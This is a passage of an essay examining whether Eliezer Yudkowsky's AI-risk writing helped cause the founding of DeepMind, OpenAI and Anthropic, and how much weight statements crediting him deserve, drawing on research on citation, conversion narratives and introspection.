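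This is a harsh standard, and it could easily apply to Yudkowsky. If the launch was as bad as he says and he was responsible for even one part in a thousand of it, then by his own arithmetic that share might outweigh everything else he has done. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum soon noticed that the same reasoning would condemn anyone who had helped to popularise AI safety. Yudkowsky had a narrower group in mind, the people who took part in the launch, and it makes sense to hold a company's founder more responsible than someone whose essays the founder may have read. But being less responsible doesn't reduce any harm the essays contributed to.

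He also seems to have lost faith in indirect strategies. In the interview about his Time article, he said that the previous 22 years or so had shown "a great lack of galaxy brained ideas playing out successfully", meaning overly clever plans. His institute had existed for nearly all of that period. He didn't say which plans he had in mind.

### How a warning might attract builders

Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised the problem in 2021, well before Altman did. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he passed on the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and speed up AI in general. Berger said he hadn't seen the movement grapple with that possibility, though he didn't say that Nielsen was right or that faster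 progress was clearly bad.

Nielsen's account fits DeepMind poorly, because the company was founded three years before the first Effective Altruism Summit. If worry about AI helped create DeepMind, that worry came from the people around the Singularity Institute. His account fits OpenAI better, since Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017.

The 2023 LessWrong post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* turns this worry into a general theory. Toxoplasma is a parasite that breeds in cats. It makes infected mice less afraid of cats, which then catch more of them and become infected. Scott Alexander had earlier used it as a metaphor for quarrels in which each side's outrage feeds the other's. The post argues that predictions of doom and advances in AI reinforce each other in a similar way.

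Warnings about AI might speed up its development by attracting engineers or investors. An engineer who hears that a machine could outthink humanity may find the problem irresistible, or may join the race in the belief that someone will build the machine anyway. An investor may see a huge opportunity in the same warning. Progress in AI then makes the warnings more newsworthy. The author points out that Yudkowsky had been predicting disaster for many years but got a Time article and a TED talk only after AI had advanced a great deal. Believers in doom also follow each new model closely and talk about it, and a public fight brings attention to both sides.

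The author lists seven pieces of evidence, but four are mainly about why the warnings spread and why AI and its critics become famous together. All four could be true without AI arriving any sooner. The case that the warnings sped up AI rests on Altman's remark and on guesses about how engineers and investors might react. The author acknowledges that the facts may not be enough to establish a true or useful theory.

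Better evidence comes from what worried people did. Altman proposed OpenAI because he thought nobody could stop AI and didn't want Google to build it first, and Jaan Tallinn backed Anthropic despite his worries about adding another lab. Each believed that AI was dangerous and that other people would build it regardless, and those two beliefs can easily lead someone to back a more careful competitor. This version of the theory is stronger than the one about investors seeking profit, because it explains why people who took Yudkowsky seriously might do what he least wanted.

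### Would companies have built it anyway?

Several commenters on the post replied that companies will pursue AGI for profit, power and status without any help from pessimists, now that everyone discusses the subject. This is convincing for the years since ChatGPT, but less so for 2010, when DeepMind's founders could find almost nobody to fund their work. Google was already pursuing AI for profit by late 2012, though, when it won the auction for Geoffrey Hinton's team, so any head start that Yudkowsky gave the industry may have been short.

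Warnings about AI can also attract people who want to profit from it. Another commenter on the "toxoplasma" post imagined a businessman hearing that a machine could kill us all and concluding that anything so powerful could surely make him a billionaire. Yudkowsky can't easily avoid this. He fears superintelligence because it could outdo people at nearly everything, which is also why it would be worth so much.

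Even if Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI, as Altman claims, AI might have advanced about as quickly without the company. One commenter doubted that OpenAI's work had made much difference. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses, in 2017, and Google had far more money. Another commenter thought that OpenAI had sped up AI development, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's later AI venture had together made it harder for companies to coordinate. Adding competitors can do this harm even if none of them invents anything, because each has to worry about what the others will release.

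One defence of Yudkowsky accepts that he influenced both DeepMind and OpenAI. It holds that without these labs, the leading AI developer might have been a hedge fund or a large technology company with no particular interest in safety. On this view, his main effect was on who led AI development, not how soon the technology arrived, and the change of leader was for the better. Yudkowsky's own comments on OpenAI's launch suggest that he would reject this credit. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the race that followed, since Google bought DeepMind and then had to compete with OpenAI.

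### What silence would have cost

A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* asked whether the world would be better off if Yudkowsky had never written about AGI and Bostrom had never published *Superintelligence*. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might have worked in secret, like Hari Seldon, the mathematician who steers the galaxy's future in Isaac Asimov's novels. Others thought this hopeless. They argued that if market forces will produce AGI sooner or later, silence would delay it only a little and leave nobody prepared for it.

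The strength of this reply depends on how people used the warning. A few years' notice helps a lot if researchers use it to find out how to control AI, but does little good otherwise. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought they had mostly wasted it, so the reply is harder for him to use than for someone more hopeful.

He could also have chosen something between publishing everything and saying nothing, such as writing for different readers. For most of his career he addressed programmers, futurists and donors, the people able to build an AI or pay for one. When he later wrote for a general audience in Time, he expected little support and did so partly because friends told him that people outside the technology industry were more open to a halt. General readers are unlikely to start an AI company after reading that AI may kill everyone. Warning the public also did not require introducing DeepMind's founders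 to an investor.

### Does an author answer for his readers?

The last reply is that causing something differs from being to blame for it. One commenter on the post wrote that you can't blame Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity for Hiroshima. The commenter wouldn't even blame Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb, without first thinking hard about what would have happened without it. For instance, without a central American project, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller might not have stopped Enrico Fermi from publishing his results on graphite reactors, which German physicists could then have read.

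The relativity paper is a poor comparison for Yudkowsky's essays because Einstein wasn't trying to influence what anyone built. His letter to the American government is much closer. It warned about a weapon, was written out of fear that the wrong people would build it first, and encouraged the government to start work. Einstein later regretted signing it. Most people wouldn't call him guilty, but they also wouldn't say he had nothing to do with the bomb.

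An author is more responsible for a reader's actions when he could have foreseen them, and most of all when he asked for them. Yudkowsky can fairly say that a founder who started an AI company after reading his later warnings was ignoring his advice. But in 1996 he was urging readers to reach the singularity as fast as possible, so anyone who took up AI because of that was doing what he had asked.

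## Why people give this credit

Jaan Tallinn and Sam Altman both chose to say that Eliezer Yudkowsky had influenced them. Most people who learn from a writer never say so in public, and those who do can choose when and to whom. Neither man has fully explained his reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from the timing and audience of each statement, any harm it did the speaker, and whether he told the same story to other people in other years.

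### What to expect from each motive

Some donors credit Yudkowsky because they are grateful. Others have to explain their gift to friends and journalists, who will wonder why they gave money to a tiny institute run by a man who left school after eighth grade. A donor may also hope that other people will give once they hear how a careful, successful person was persuaded.

The head of an AI lab has more to gain from crediting Yudkowsky, though he may just be teasing. He can show that he worried about safety before critics told him to. He can also weaken Yudkowsky's attacks somewhat by presenting him as someone who helped inspire the company. Engineers who grew up reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story may warm to a founder who admires him, and if AI turns out badly, the founder can share the responsibility with Yudkowsky.

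| Motive | Likely timing | Likely audience | Cost to the speaker | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor: gratitude | Any time, even with nothing to gain | Anyone, including Yudkowsky | Small | The same story for years |
| Donor: explaining a gift | Soon after giving, or when someone asks | Journalists, friends, other donors | Small | The reasons may get tidier |
| Donor: drawing in other donors | While the charity needs money | Rich people and their advisers | Reputation, if the charity does badly | Lasts as long as the donor's support |
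| Lab leader: showing early concern | When critics call the lab reckless | Regulators, reporters, staff | Small | Always stresses the danger |
| Lab leader: disarming a critic | When the critic is getting attention | The critic and his readers | Raises the critic's standing | Stops when the critic matters less |
| Lab leader: appealing to recruits | While hiring | Engineers who admire the critic | May put off other recruits | Varies with the audience |
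| Lab leader: sharing responsibility | When the public is frightened | The general public | Admits there is something to answer for | Credit can turn into blame |
| Lab leader: teasing | During a quarrel | Onlookers who get the joke | Ill will | The speaker may refuse to explain |

These are common-sense expectations, and one person can have several motives at once.

When Tallinn talked to GiveWell in 2011, he wanted the charity evaluator to think well of the Singularity Institute. There is no sign that he misreported how he had discovered it, but his motive makes the statement weaker evidence, because someone with the same motive might have said it even if it were untrue.

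A statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares admitted helping DeepMind even though the readers they most want to persuade are likely to think less of them for it.

### Paying a debt or making a case

Researchers have studied acknowledgement most closely in academic papers. The sociologist Robert Merton thought scientists cite each other to acknowledge the work they relied on, because open acknowledgement is all they can give in return. Another sociologist, Nigel Gilbert, argued in *Referencing as persuasion* (1977) that they cite to win an argument, so they choose papers their readers already consider important and correct. He thought they may even cite respected papers that have little to do with their own, to "shine in their reflected glory".

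Jeppe Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* reviews attempts to find out who was right. The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well, and worked out which earlier writings each one had used. By their count, the papers needed at least 719 references to cover those influences but had only 216, or 30%. Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa about 900 references in their recent articles. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important, and about 70% of the references had more than one motive. But his respondents probably took "persuasion" to mean building a case, which is an honest reason to cite someone.

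Later studies found evidence against the more cynical version of Gilbert's idea. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, with a slight preference for the less famous. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield reasoned that if authors cite authorities mainly to impress, they should keep those citations when they have room for only a few references. In all four fields they studied, papers with shorter reference lists had a smaller share of authoritative sources.

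Blog posts don't follow the rules of academic papers, but the research still helps in judging what Altman wrote in 2015. Gilbert would have expected him to recommend Nick Bostrom, an Oxford professor, rather than Yudkowsky. The MacRobertses' count is even more relevant, because if scholars leave out most of their influences in papers, where they are supposed to name them, then Yudkowsky's absence from a blog post is very weak evidence that he had no influence.

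### Thanks, a taunt or a defence

In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for it. A Bloomberg newsletter, reposted by a blog as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), quotes the remark, compares the post to rubbing salt in a wound, and suggests it could be read as trolling. Yudkowsky said he couldn't know whether Altman was trolling, and Altman declined to comment.

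The details make sense if Altman meant to thank Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky probably did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, and this was not yet widely known. Someone who only wanted to hurt Yudkowsky could have stopped after the first sentence. The two men also seem to have been on speaking terms, and the Bloomberg writer saw a photo of them together as a sign that their quarrel might not be very serious.

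But people usually thank someone for help he meant to give. Yudkowsky had already condemned OpenAI's launch in public, so Altman could hardly have expected him to welcome credit for it. Altman chose the compliment most likely to hurt him. Altman has also joked about the end of the world. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* quotes him predicting that outcome, but adding that in the meantime "there will be great companies".

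Praise can hurt people even when no harm is intended. In March 2026, when many programmers feared losing their jobs to AI, Altman posted a message thanking people who wrote software by hand "for getting us to this point". SFist's *Sam Altman Posts Tone Deaf Tweet Thanking Coders for Making Themselves Obsolete* (2026) suggested that it might have been years since he knew anyone who still coded by hand. He may have been equally slow to notice how his praise would sound to Yudkowsky.

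Altman might also have been defending his own work. A peace prize would be a strange reward for hastening AGI unless doing so made the world safer, and he argued for something close to that later the same month. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he distinguished between AGI coming soon or late, and between it then improving slowly or quickly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was soon and slow.

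Altman's argument was partly about computer chips. If AGI comes late, the world will have accumulated more computing power that existing AI can't fully exploit. Whoever then finds the missing idea could use all that power at once, and the system could improve very fast. If AGI comes while computing power is scarcer, each step should be smaller, and people will have more time to study the systems and adapt. Altman also thought AI developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon.

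If the argument is right, Yudkowsky made everyone safer by getting people to start early, although by then he was trying to do the opposite. The argument is also very convenient for OpenAI, because it implies that the company's speed makes AI safer. It depends on chips piling up whether or not anyone builds advanced AI early. If early successes such as ChatGPT persuade companies to buy far more chips, starting early removes less of the danger.

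Altman acknowledged the risk of AGI while defending it. Eight days before the post, Bove reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (2023) that Altman thought a bad outcome would mean "lights-out for all of us". The previous December, Altman had written that there would be scary moments on the way to AGI, but that the upsides made it worthwhile.

Much of the remaining evidence fits all three readings. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, so Altman had reason to feel grateful, to gloat, or to justify what he was doing. The photo could show two friends or two opponents sharing a joke. Commentators have also read his words in opposite ways. Smoking Robot took them as a swipe, while Alton's Spectator article *The end is nigh* repeated the phrase "critical in the decision" as straightforward credit.

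Altman is less likely to have wanted to show how early he had worried about safety. He credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, not with alerting them to its dangers, and his own 2015 blog posts would have been much better evidence of his early concern. A LessWrong user who reprinted the posts in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* was surprised that so few people had read them.

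Altman probably believed the compliment, knew that Yudkowsky would dislike it, and thought that hastening AGI was good. The last of these has the most support, because he argued for AGI at length elsewhere. It is much harder to tell how unkind he meant to be. He also risked almost nothing by posting it, so the post doesn't deserve the extra weight of an admission that could hurt him.

### Did Altman court the safety community?

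Some of Altman's critics in the effective altruism movement suspect he realised early on that the movement could make building AGI look as shameful as working for a tobacco company. They think that is why he talked about safety, took Open Philanthropy's money and hired prominent safety researchers. In their view, once ChatGPT had made OpenAI much more powerful than the movement, he no longer needed its approval and started to distance himself.

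People who have worked with Altman have made related complaints. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that Dario Amodei, before he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, thought Altman told people whatever they wanted to hear to get their agreement, and that they discovered the truth too late.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker interviewed Altman and more than a hundred other people about him. The description of their New Yorker Radio Hour interview, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* (2026), gives a recent example of how quickly he can change position. After Anthropic refused to let the Trump administration use its AI to power autonomous weapons and aid mass surveillance, Altman publicly supported Anthropic. Within days, he made a deal with the Pentagon for OpenAI to replace it.

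The timing of Altman's first warnings is a good reason to doubt that his concern was fake from the start. He published them in February 2015, three months before he proposed an AI lab to Elon Musk, so he had no AGI company to protect from criticism. He may already have been thinking about starting one, but nobody has produced evidence of that. When challenged on this point, one person who proposed the theory accepted that Altman probably had some real concern.

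A contributor to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, was around the AI risk community when OpenAI began, and also thinks the founders were sincere. People in that community were discussing whether to start something like OpenAI, though the most careful opposed it. In 2015 hardly anyone expected AI to make a profit, so the first donors probably didn't expect to get their money back. The contributor adds that OpenAI first asked AI risk charities for money, and turned to investors because it couldn't keep up with DeepMind without more computing power. This is one person's recollection, but the emails between the founders support much of it.

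Altman has also kept talking about safety. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). His critics could say he was again telling people what they wanted to hear. But if they treat his warnings as attempts to win people over and his silences as proof that he has stopped trying, nothing he says can count against their theory. Sacrifices he made for safety, such as delaying a product or losing a contract, would be better evidence.

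The 2023 post doesn't fit well with the theory that Altman was trying to charm Yudkowsky, because it praised Yudkowsky for hastening the disaster he feared. A better example might be Altman's decision to send a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* to Soares at MIRI before publishing it. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares recounts telling Altman that giving everyone equal access to early AGI sounded like putting "a nuclear bomb in every household".

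Altman thanked Soares, among others, at the end of the published essay. Readers could easily have concluded that Soares, MIRI's president, approved of the plan. This is close to what Gilbert described, since naming a respected person can support an argument even when that person disagrees with it. But Altman may have been following the custom of thanking everyone who reads a draft. Soares published his comments, which let people see how much he and Altman disagreed.

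OpenAI now clearly finds it useful to cite the influence of Yudkowsky's side as a cause of harm as well as a source of progress. After someone attacked Altman in 2026, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, linked the attack to the "Doomers" and their dark view of humanity. NonZero Newsletter quotes him as saying that ideas like theirs "do have consequences". Lehane was not speaking about how OpenAI began, and he and Altman could both be right, since the same ideas can affect people in different ways.

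The safety community's goodwill was probably worth more to Altman before ChatGPT than after it. That doesn't show he pretended to share its fears, since people often have both selfish and honest reasons for staying on good terms with others.

### Tallinn and the stories converts tell

Tallinn's account of how Yudkowsky changed his mind resembles a religious conversion story in some ways. He found a text, studied it for most of a year, met the author, and reorganised his working life around what he learned. Sociologists of religion have long had to decide how far to trust stories like this.

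Hardly anyone records a conversion as it happens, so researchers usually rely on what converts say afterwards. According to Warburg, in *Theorising Conversion*, the British sociologist James Beckford gave a much-needed warning against trusting those accounts uncritically. Snow and Machalek, in *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), cite Beckford's 1978 work on conversion as one of many accounts of "biographical reconstruction", in which converts reinterpret their past to fit what they now believe.

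David Snow saw this happen during a year and a half among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. One young man had believed as a hippie that he needed no possessions to be happy. After joining, he said he had been blind to how miserable he was. Snow found that converts often exaggerated and sometimes made things up, but he and Richard Machalek didn't accuse them of trying to deceive anyone. The two sociologists thought that converts had come to see their old lives differently and remembered them accordingly. They thought everyone does this to some extent, but converts do it much more.

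People have to tell their stories already knowing how they ended, which may partly explain why they give this credit. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon shows how this can mislead researchers, using a well-known 1965 study in which John Lofland and Rodney Stark concluded that people who joined the Unification Church had usually been under unusual strain beforehand. McKinnon points out that a conversion story needs a problem for the conversion to solve, so converts may describe ordinary troubles as a crisis. He adds that later studies have mostly found biographical reconstruction, in which converts reinterpret their past, useful for understanding converts to other groups.

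Popular Science presents the first essay Tallinn read as a prophecy of doom, though the essay welcomed the singularity. In hindsight, Tallinn could naturally have remembered it as the first of the warnings that later persuaded him, but the magazine's writer could have made that connection instead.

In other respects Tallinn doesn't behave like the converts Snow and Machalek described. The converts explained everything that happened to them by a single cause, while Tallinn has considered several ways an AI disaster could occur and changed his mind about which is most likely. The converts also resisted comparing their beliefs with anyone else's. When a newcomer compared Nichiren Shoshu's recruiting to Christian witnessing, a longtime member angrily insisted they were nothing alike. Tallinn compares humans facing AI to chimpanzees facing humans, and he says that I. J. Good had Yudkowsky's most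 persuasive idea first. In his published accounts, he also doesn't describe his years at Skype as a time of blindness.

People who leave a movement also reinterpret the past. McKinnon notes that former believers tell a different story from current ones, and that neither version is necessarily more accurate. This is a reason to treat Thiel's unflattering memories of the institute with the same caution as Tallinn's fond ones.

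Gratitude and a wish to explain his choices seem to be Tallinn's most likely motives for crediting Yudkowsky. He has told much the same story for fifteen years, to very different audiences, and he still credits Yudkowsky even though MIRI now receives only a small part of what he gives away. Someone telling the story to raise money would have had less reason to continue. Tallinn does have other reasons to tell it. A recommendation from GiveWell could have brought the institute more donors, and describing himself on podcasts as a programmer who found no bug in the argument helps him persuade listeners that AI is dangerous. The conclusion about his motives is still firmer than any about Altman's, because Tallinn has given much more evidence.

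His donations show that he is worried about AI, but they are weaker evidence that Yudkowsky caused the worry, since he would have given just as much if someone else had convinced him. The email he sent before they met is better evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, because he wrote it without knowing what would happen later.

His explanation for investing in AI companies may well be true, but it deserves more caution because he gave it to Semafor after he had invested, and it presents a profitable decision very favorably.

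## How much a credit statement can prove

People with no motive to mislead can still be wrong about who influenced them. Historians of ideas have long argued over how to show that one thinker influenced another, and psychologists have tested how well people can report the causes of their own judgements. Both questions bear on the word "critical" in Sam Altman's post. Even if Altman remembers reading Yudkowsky, he can't know from memory what he would have done otherwise.

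### Similar ideas and other sources

Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, complained in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) that his colleagues were too quick to find influences. He thought three conditions should be met before they said that one writer influenced another. The two writers' doctrines must be genuinely similar, the later writer must have had no other source for the doctrine, and it must be very unlikely that the later writer worked it out alone.

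Skinner applied these conditions to a line of influence that historians had traced from Machiavelli through Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Lord Bolingbroke to the politician Edmund Burke, whom they saw as responding to Bolingbroke. Skinner thought the links did not meet the conditions.

One could draw a similar line of influence from I. J. Good through Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom to Altman. The ideas in Altman's 2015 blog posts are certainly similar to Yudkowsky's, and coincidence is unlikely, given what Altman was reading. But Altman could have found all the main ideas in Bostrom's work, so the case for Yudkowsky's influence doesn't meet the condition about other sources.

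That condition is too strict for anyone who reads widely. If someone reads two books that make the same argument, neither author can count as an influence, even if the reader talks about both books constantly. Hyrkkänen (1983) criticized the same habit among historians in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa* and concluded that it is "practically impossible to prove intellectual influence".

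There is little doubt about which source Jaan Tallinn used, because he can still answer questions about it and the email he sent Yudkowsky before they met supports his account. It is much less clear what would have happened without that source. He might have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and come to the same conclusion seven years later.

Skinner's conditions are more useful when the only evidence of influence is a resemblance. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare an international summit on AI safety for the British government, visited the Beijing Academy of AI and was struck by how much its list of risks looked like one from a LessWrong post. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from the organisation that runs LessWrong, quotes him in a passage on how far the forum's ideas have spread. But Clifford said he didn't know how much of the resemblance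 was causal. He pointed out that Chinese and Western experts had been talking to each other about AI safety for some time. The Chinese researchers could also have thought of the risks independently, since the list included fairly obvious ones, such as AI that copies itself and AI that helps people make biological or nuclear weapons.

### What people know about their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, argues that people are often wrong about what caused their own judgements. It draws on older research and several of their own experiments.

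In one study, experimenters asked 52 shoppers at a bargain store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Shoppers gave reasons such as the knit or feel of the material, and none mentioned position. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it, and some seemed to question the interviewer's sanity.

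In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Nisbett and Wilson expected those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon", for example, to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all eight word pairs, memorising the words doubled the average share of such answers, from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

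In a third experiment, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns in the bath. Nisbett and Wilson removed descriptive passages from some copies. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but readers said the passages had made it more powerful.

People can also miss help that another person has given them. Nisbett and Wilson cited a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Most people then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third said his hint had helped. A psychology professor in the experiment instead reported picturing monkeys swinging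 through trees.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who are asked why they did something think of a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, instead of looking up the answer in memory. When the two psychologists described their experiments to outsiders and asked what had affected the participants, the outsiders' guesses were much like the participants' own explanations.

If they are right, a founder who is asked why he started an AI company will pick whatever sounds like a good reason. An essay about superintelligence sounds much better than boredom, a friend's encouragement or a rival's head start, so people may give Yudkowsky's writing more credit than it deserves. They may also give him too little credit if, like Maier, he nudged them toward an idea they later remembered as their own.

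Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant had seen only one version of an experiment. The researchers could detect the effect of "ocean" and "moon" because they compared groups, but a student who saw one list had nothing to compare it with. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking about if asked at the time. They expected much worse answers to a "why" question asked afterwards.

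In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers may not have been wrong about their reasons. A shopper working from left to right could have kept preferring the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. That rule would favour the right-hand side without the shopper thinking about position. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people usually name the right cause when it is easy to notice and a plausible reason for what they did.

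Tallinn spent a long time reading Yudkowsky's posts, which is easy to notice and very different from glancing at stockings for a few seconds. He can therefore reliably report that he read Yudkowsky, agreed with him and wanted to meet him. But he has no special access to what he would have come to believe without those posts, and the same limit applies to Altman when he calls Yudkowsky "critical".

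### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 200 people have founded AI labs, and a certain writer was critical to the decision for 100 of them, meaning they would not have started a lab without him. Before we hear from a particular founder, the chance that the writer was critical to that founder's decision is 50%.

Suppose that 30% of the founders who needed the writer say so in public, and 10% of the others say the same thing, perhaps because they misremember or want to be generous. That makes 30 true statements and 10 false ones, so any one of these 40 statements has a 75% chance of being true.

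The result changes if founders have other reasons to give credit, such as gratitude, teasing or a wish to disarm a critic. Suppose that 25% of the founders who didn't need the writer credit him anyway. There are now 30 true statements and 25 false ones, so the chance that any one of them is true is 30 in 55, or about 55%. The founder uses the same words in both cases, but in the second they provide hardly any evidence.

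The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

The statement multiplies the odds by 3 in the first case and by only 1.2 in the second. The starting odds also matter a great deal. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate that the writer was critical should raise it to 25% after hearing the more informative statement.

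| Chance beforehand | Founders who say it when true | Founders who say it when false | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | About 55% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But Altman's post looks more like the second row than the first, because he could have written it out of thanks, mockery or self-defence whether or not Yudkowsky had been crucial.

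Silence is also evidence, though usually weak. In the first case, 70% of the founders who needed the writer never mention him, compared with 90% of those who didn't. A founder's silence therefore lowers the chance that the writer was critical from 50% to about 44%. For the same reason, the absence of Yudkowsky from OpenAI's 2015 emails should modestly lower estimates that he was critical there.

Two independent statements of the more informative kind would multiply the odds by 9, raising a probability of 50% to 90%. Tallinn has told his story at least six times, but the later tellings add little because someone who has already told a story in public will probably tell it again, whether or not it is true. His email adds much more, although it is better evidence that the essays persuaded him than that nothing else could have.

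### More than one critical person

Suppose a lab needs a founder, an investor and a chief scientist, none of whom could be replaced. The lab wouldn't exist if any of the three were missing, so each can truthfully say that it depended entirely on them. Their claims add up to 300% because each is about what would have happened without a different person.

One method of dividing the credit so that it adds up to 100% comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It considers every order in which the people could join, and each time credits the person whose arrival makes the lab possible. Here that is always the last to arrive. Each of the three comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third. A third is a reasonable share of a prize, but the lab would not have existed without the investor, so the share doesn't measure how much less likely the lab would have been without that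 person.

If a lab needs a founder and only one of two willing investors, neither investor is critical, even if one of them paid for everything, because the other would have stepped in. Shapley's method still gives each investor a sixth of the credit and the founder two-thirds. If the financier David Gammon would have funded DeepMind in Peter Thiel's place, then Thiel was not critical to its existence, and neither was anyone who introduced him to its founders.

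Real careers are more complicated. Neel Nanda, who leads research on understanding AI systems at Google DeepMind, described his in detail for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At 17 or 18 he went to a summer camp run by people from that community. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group, but he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague".

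In his second year he had a call with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which put him in touch with people doing the work. After graduating he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of internships instead. Anthropic hired him after that, and he found he was well suited to the research. He says it was "pretty overdetermined" from then on that he would stay in the field.

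Without the Harry Potter story, Nanda might never have met these people, and without the call he might be a trader. Yudkowsky and the careers adviser could both have been critical to his decision. An interviewer who asked about only one of these influences would hear a true but incomplete account.

An influence can also change when something happens without changing whether it happens. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks having friends at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously "sped me up" by perhaps six months. An estimate like that would be much easier to assess than the word "critical", but few people who credit Yudkowsky give one.

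### The people who never testify

Journalists ask founders and donors what influenced them because of what they founded or funded. Hardly anyone asks a programmer who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2008, was unmoved, and kept working on databases. Holden Karnofsky's doubts about the institute in 2011 are on record only because he ran a charity evaluator that published its conversations. Ray Kurzweil's influence on Shane Legg is known because interviewers asked Legg how he had made his forecast.

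People who came to the same view in another way are just as easy to miss. They have no reason to mention Yudkowsky, so they won't appear in a collection of statements about him.

Some people fall between the persuaded and the unmoved. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and LessWrong in high school, but he didn't expect AGI any time soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. In 2015 he would have counted as a reader whom Yudkowsky had failed to persuade about AI, but today he could be counted either way.

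Selection can also hide influence. A founder who took up AI because of Yudkowsky may prefer not to say so, now that Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the work. Someone who read him and was put off the subject won't appear in the acknowledgements of AI papers.

### Whom Anthropic's founders credit

Anthropic is a useful check on these stories because its founders left OpenAI to build a lab with more emphasis on safety. If Yudkowsky's writing moves people to start AI labs, the founders' accounts are a good place to look for evidence of it.

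*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for about $3 million, says that leaders at four or more of the five biggest AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI) "have clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". Lightcone repeated the sentence a year later when it was raising money again.

The claim may still be right, but it is not only about Yudkowsky. Thousands of people have written for LessWrong and the research forum attached to it, including some of Yudkowsky's best-known opponents in technical debates. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, published one of his most influential essays there. A leader who learned about AI risk from Christiano would count toward the four companies even if they had taken little from Yudkowsky directly.

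The founders' own accounts are less dramatic. Benjamin Mann credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he read in 2016, with convincing him that the danger was real. In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic released in 2024, Jared Kaplan said he went into AI because he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Dario Amodei recalled showing him one AI result after another.

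Documents from the time record Amodei's own early views. In the 2011 call with Tallinn, he said the institute's framework might be completely off. Five years later he and Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four colleagues. They acknowledged that MIRI had studied some of the same problems, but more philosophically and with little attention to modern machine learning. They meant to do practical experiments instead, and thought that talk of extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

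These founders knew about Yudkowsky's institute and thought it worth mentioning, but in these accounts they credit other people or explain how their own approach differs. He may still have influenced them more than the accounts suggest, because Bostrom drew on his work and scholars leave out most of their influences even in academic papers. According to Semafor, Tallinn and Amodei also met through MIRI, so Yudkowsky probably helped Anthropic find an investor, much as he had helped DeepMind. The evidence that he founded MIRI is stronger than the evidence that he persuaded Amodei of anything.

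### What people in the field say drew them in

A survey avoids some of these problems because it asks everyone in a group the same question, whether or not they have a good story about Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy ran one between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who worked on it, describes the respondents as people doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future. Many worked on AI risk, but others worked on preventing pandemics or building the effective altruism movement.

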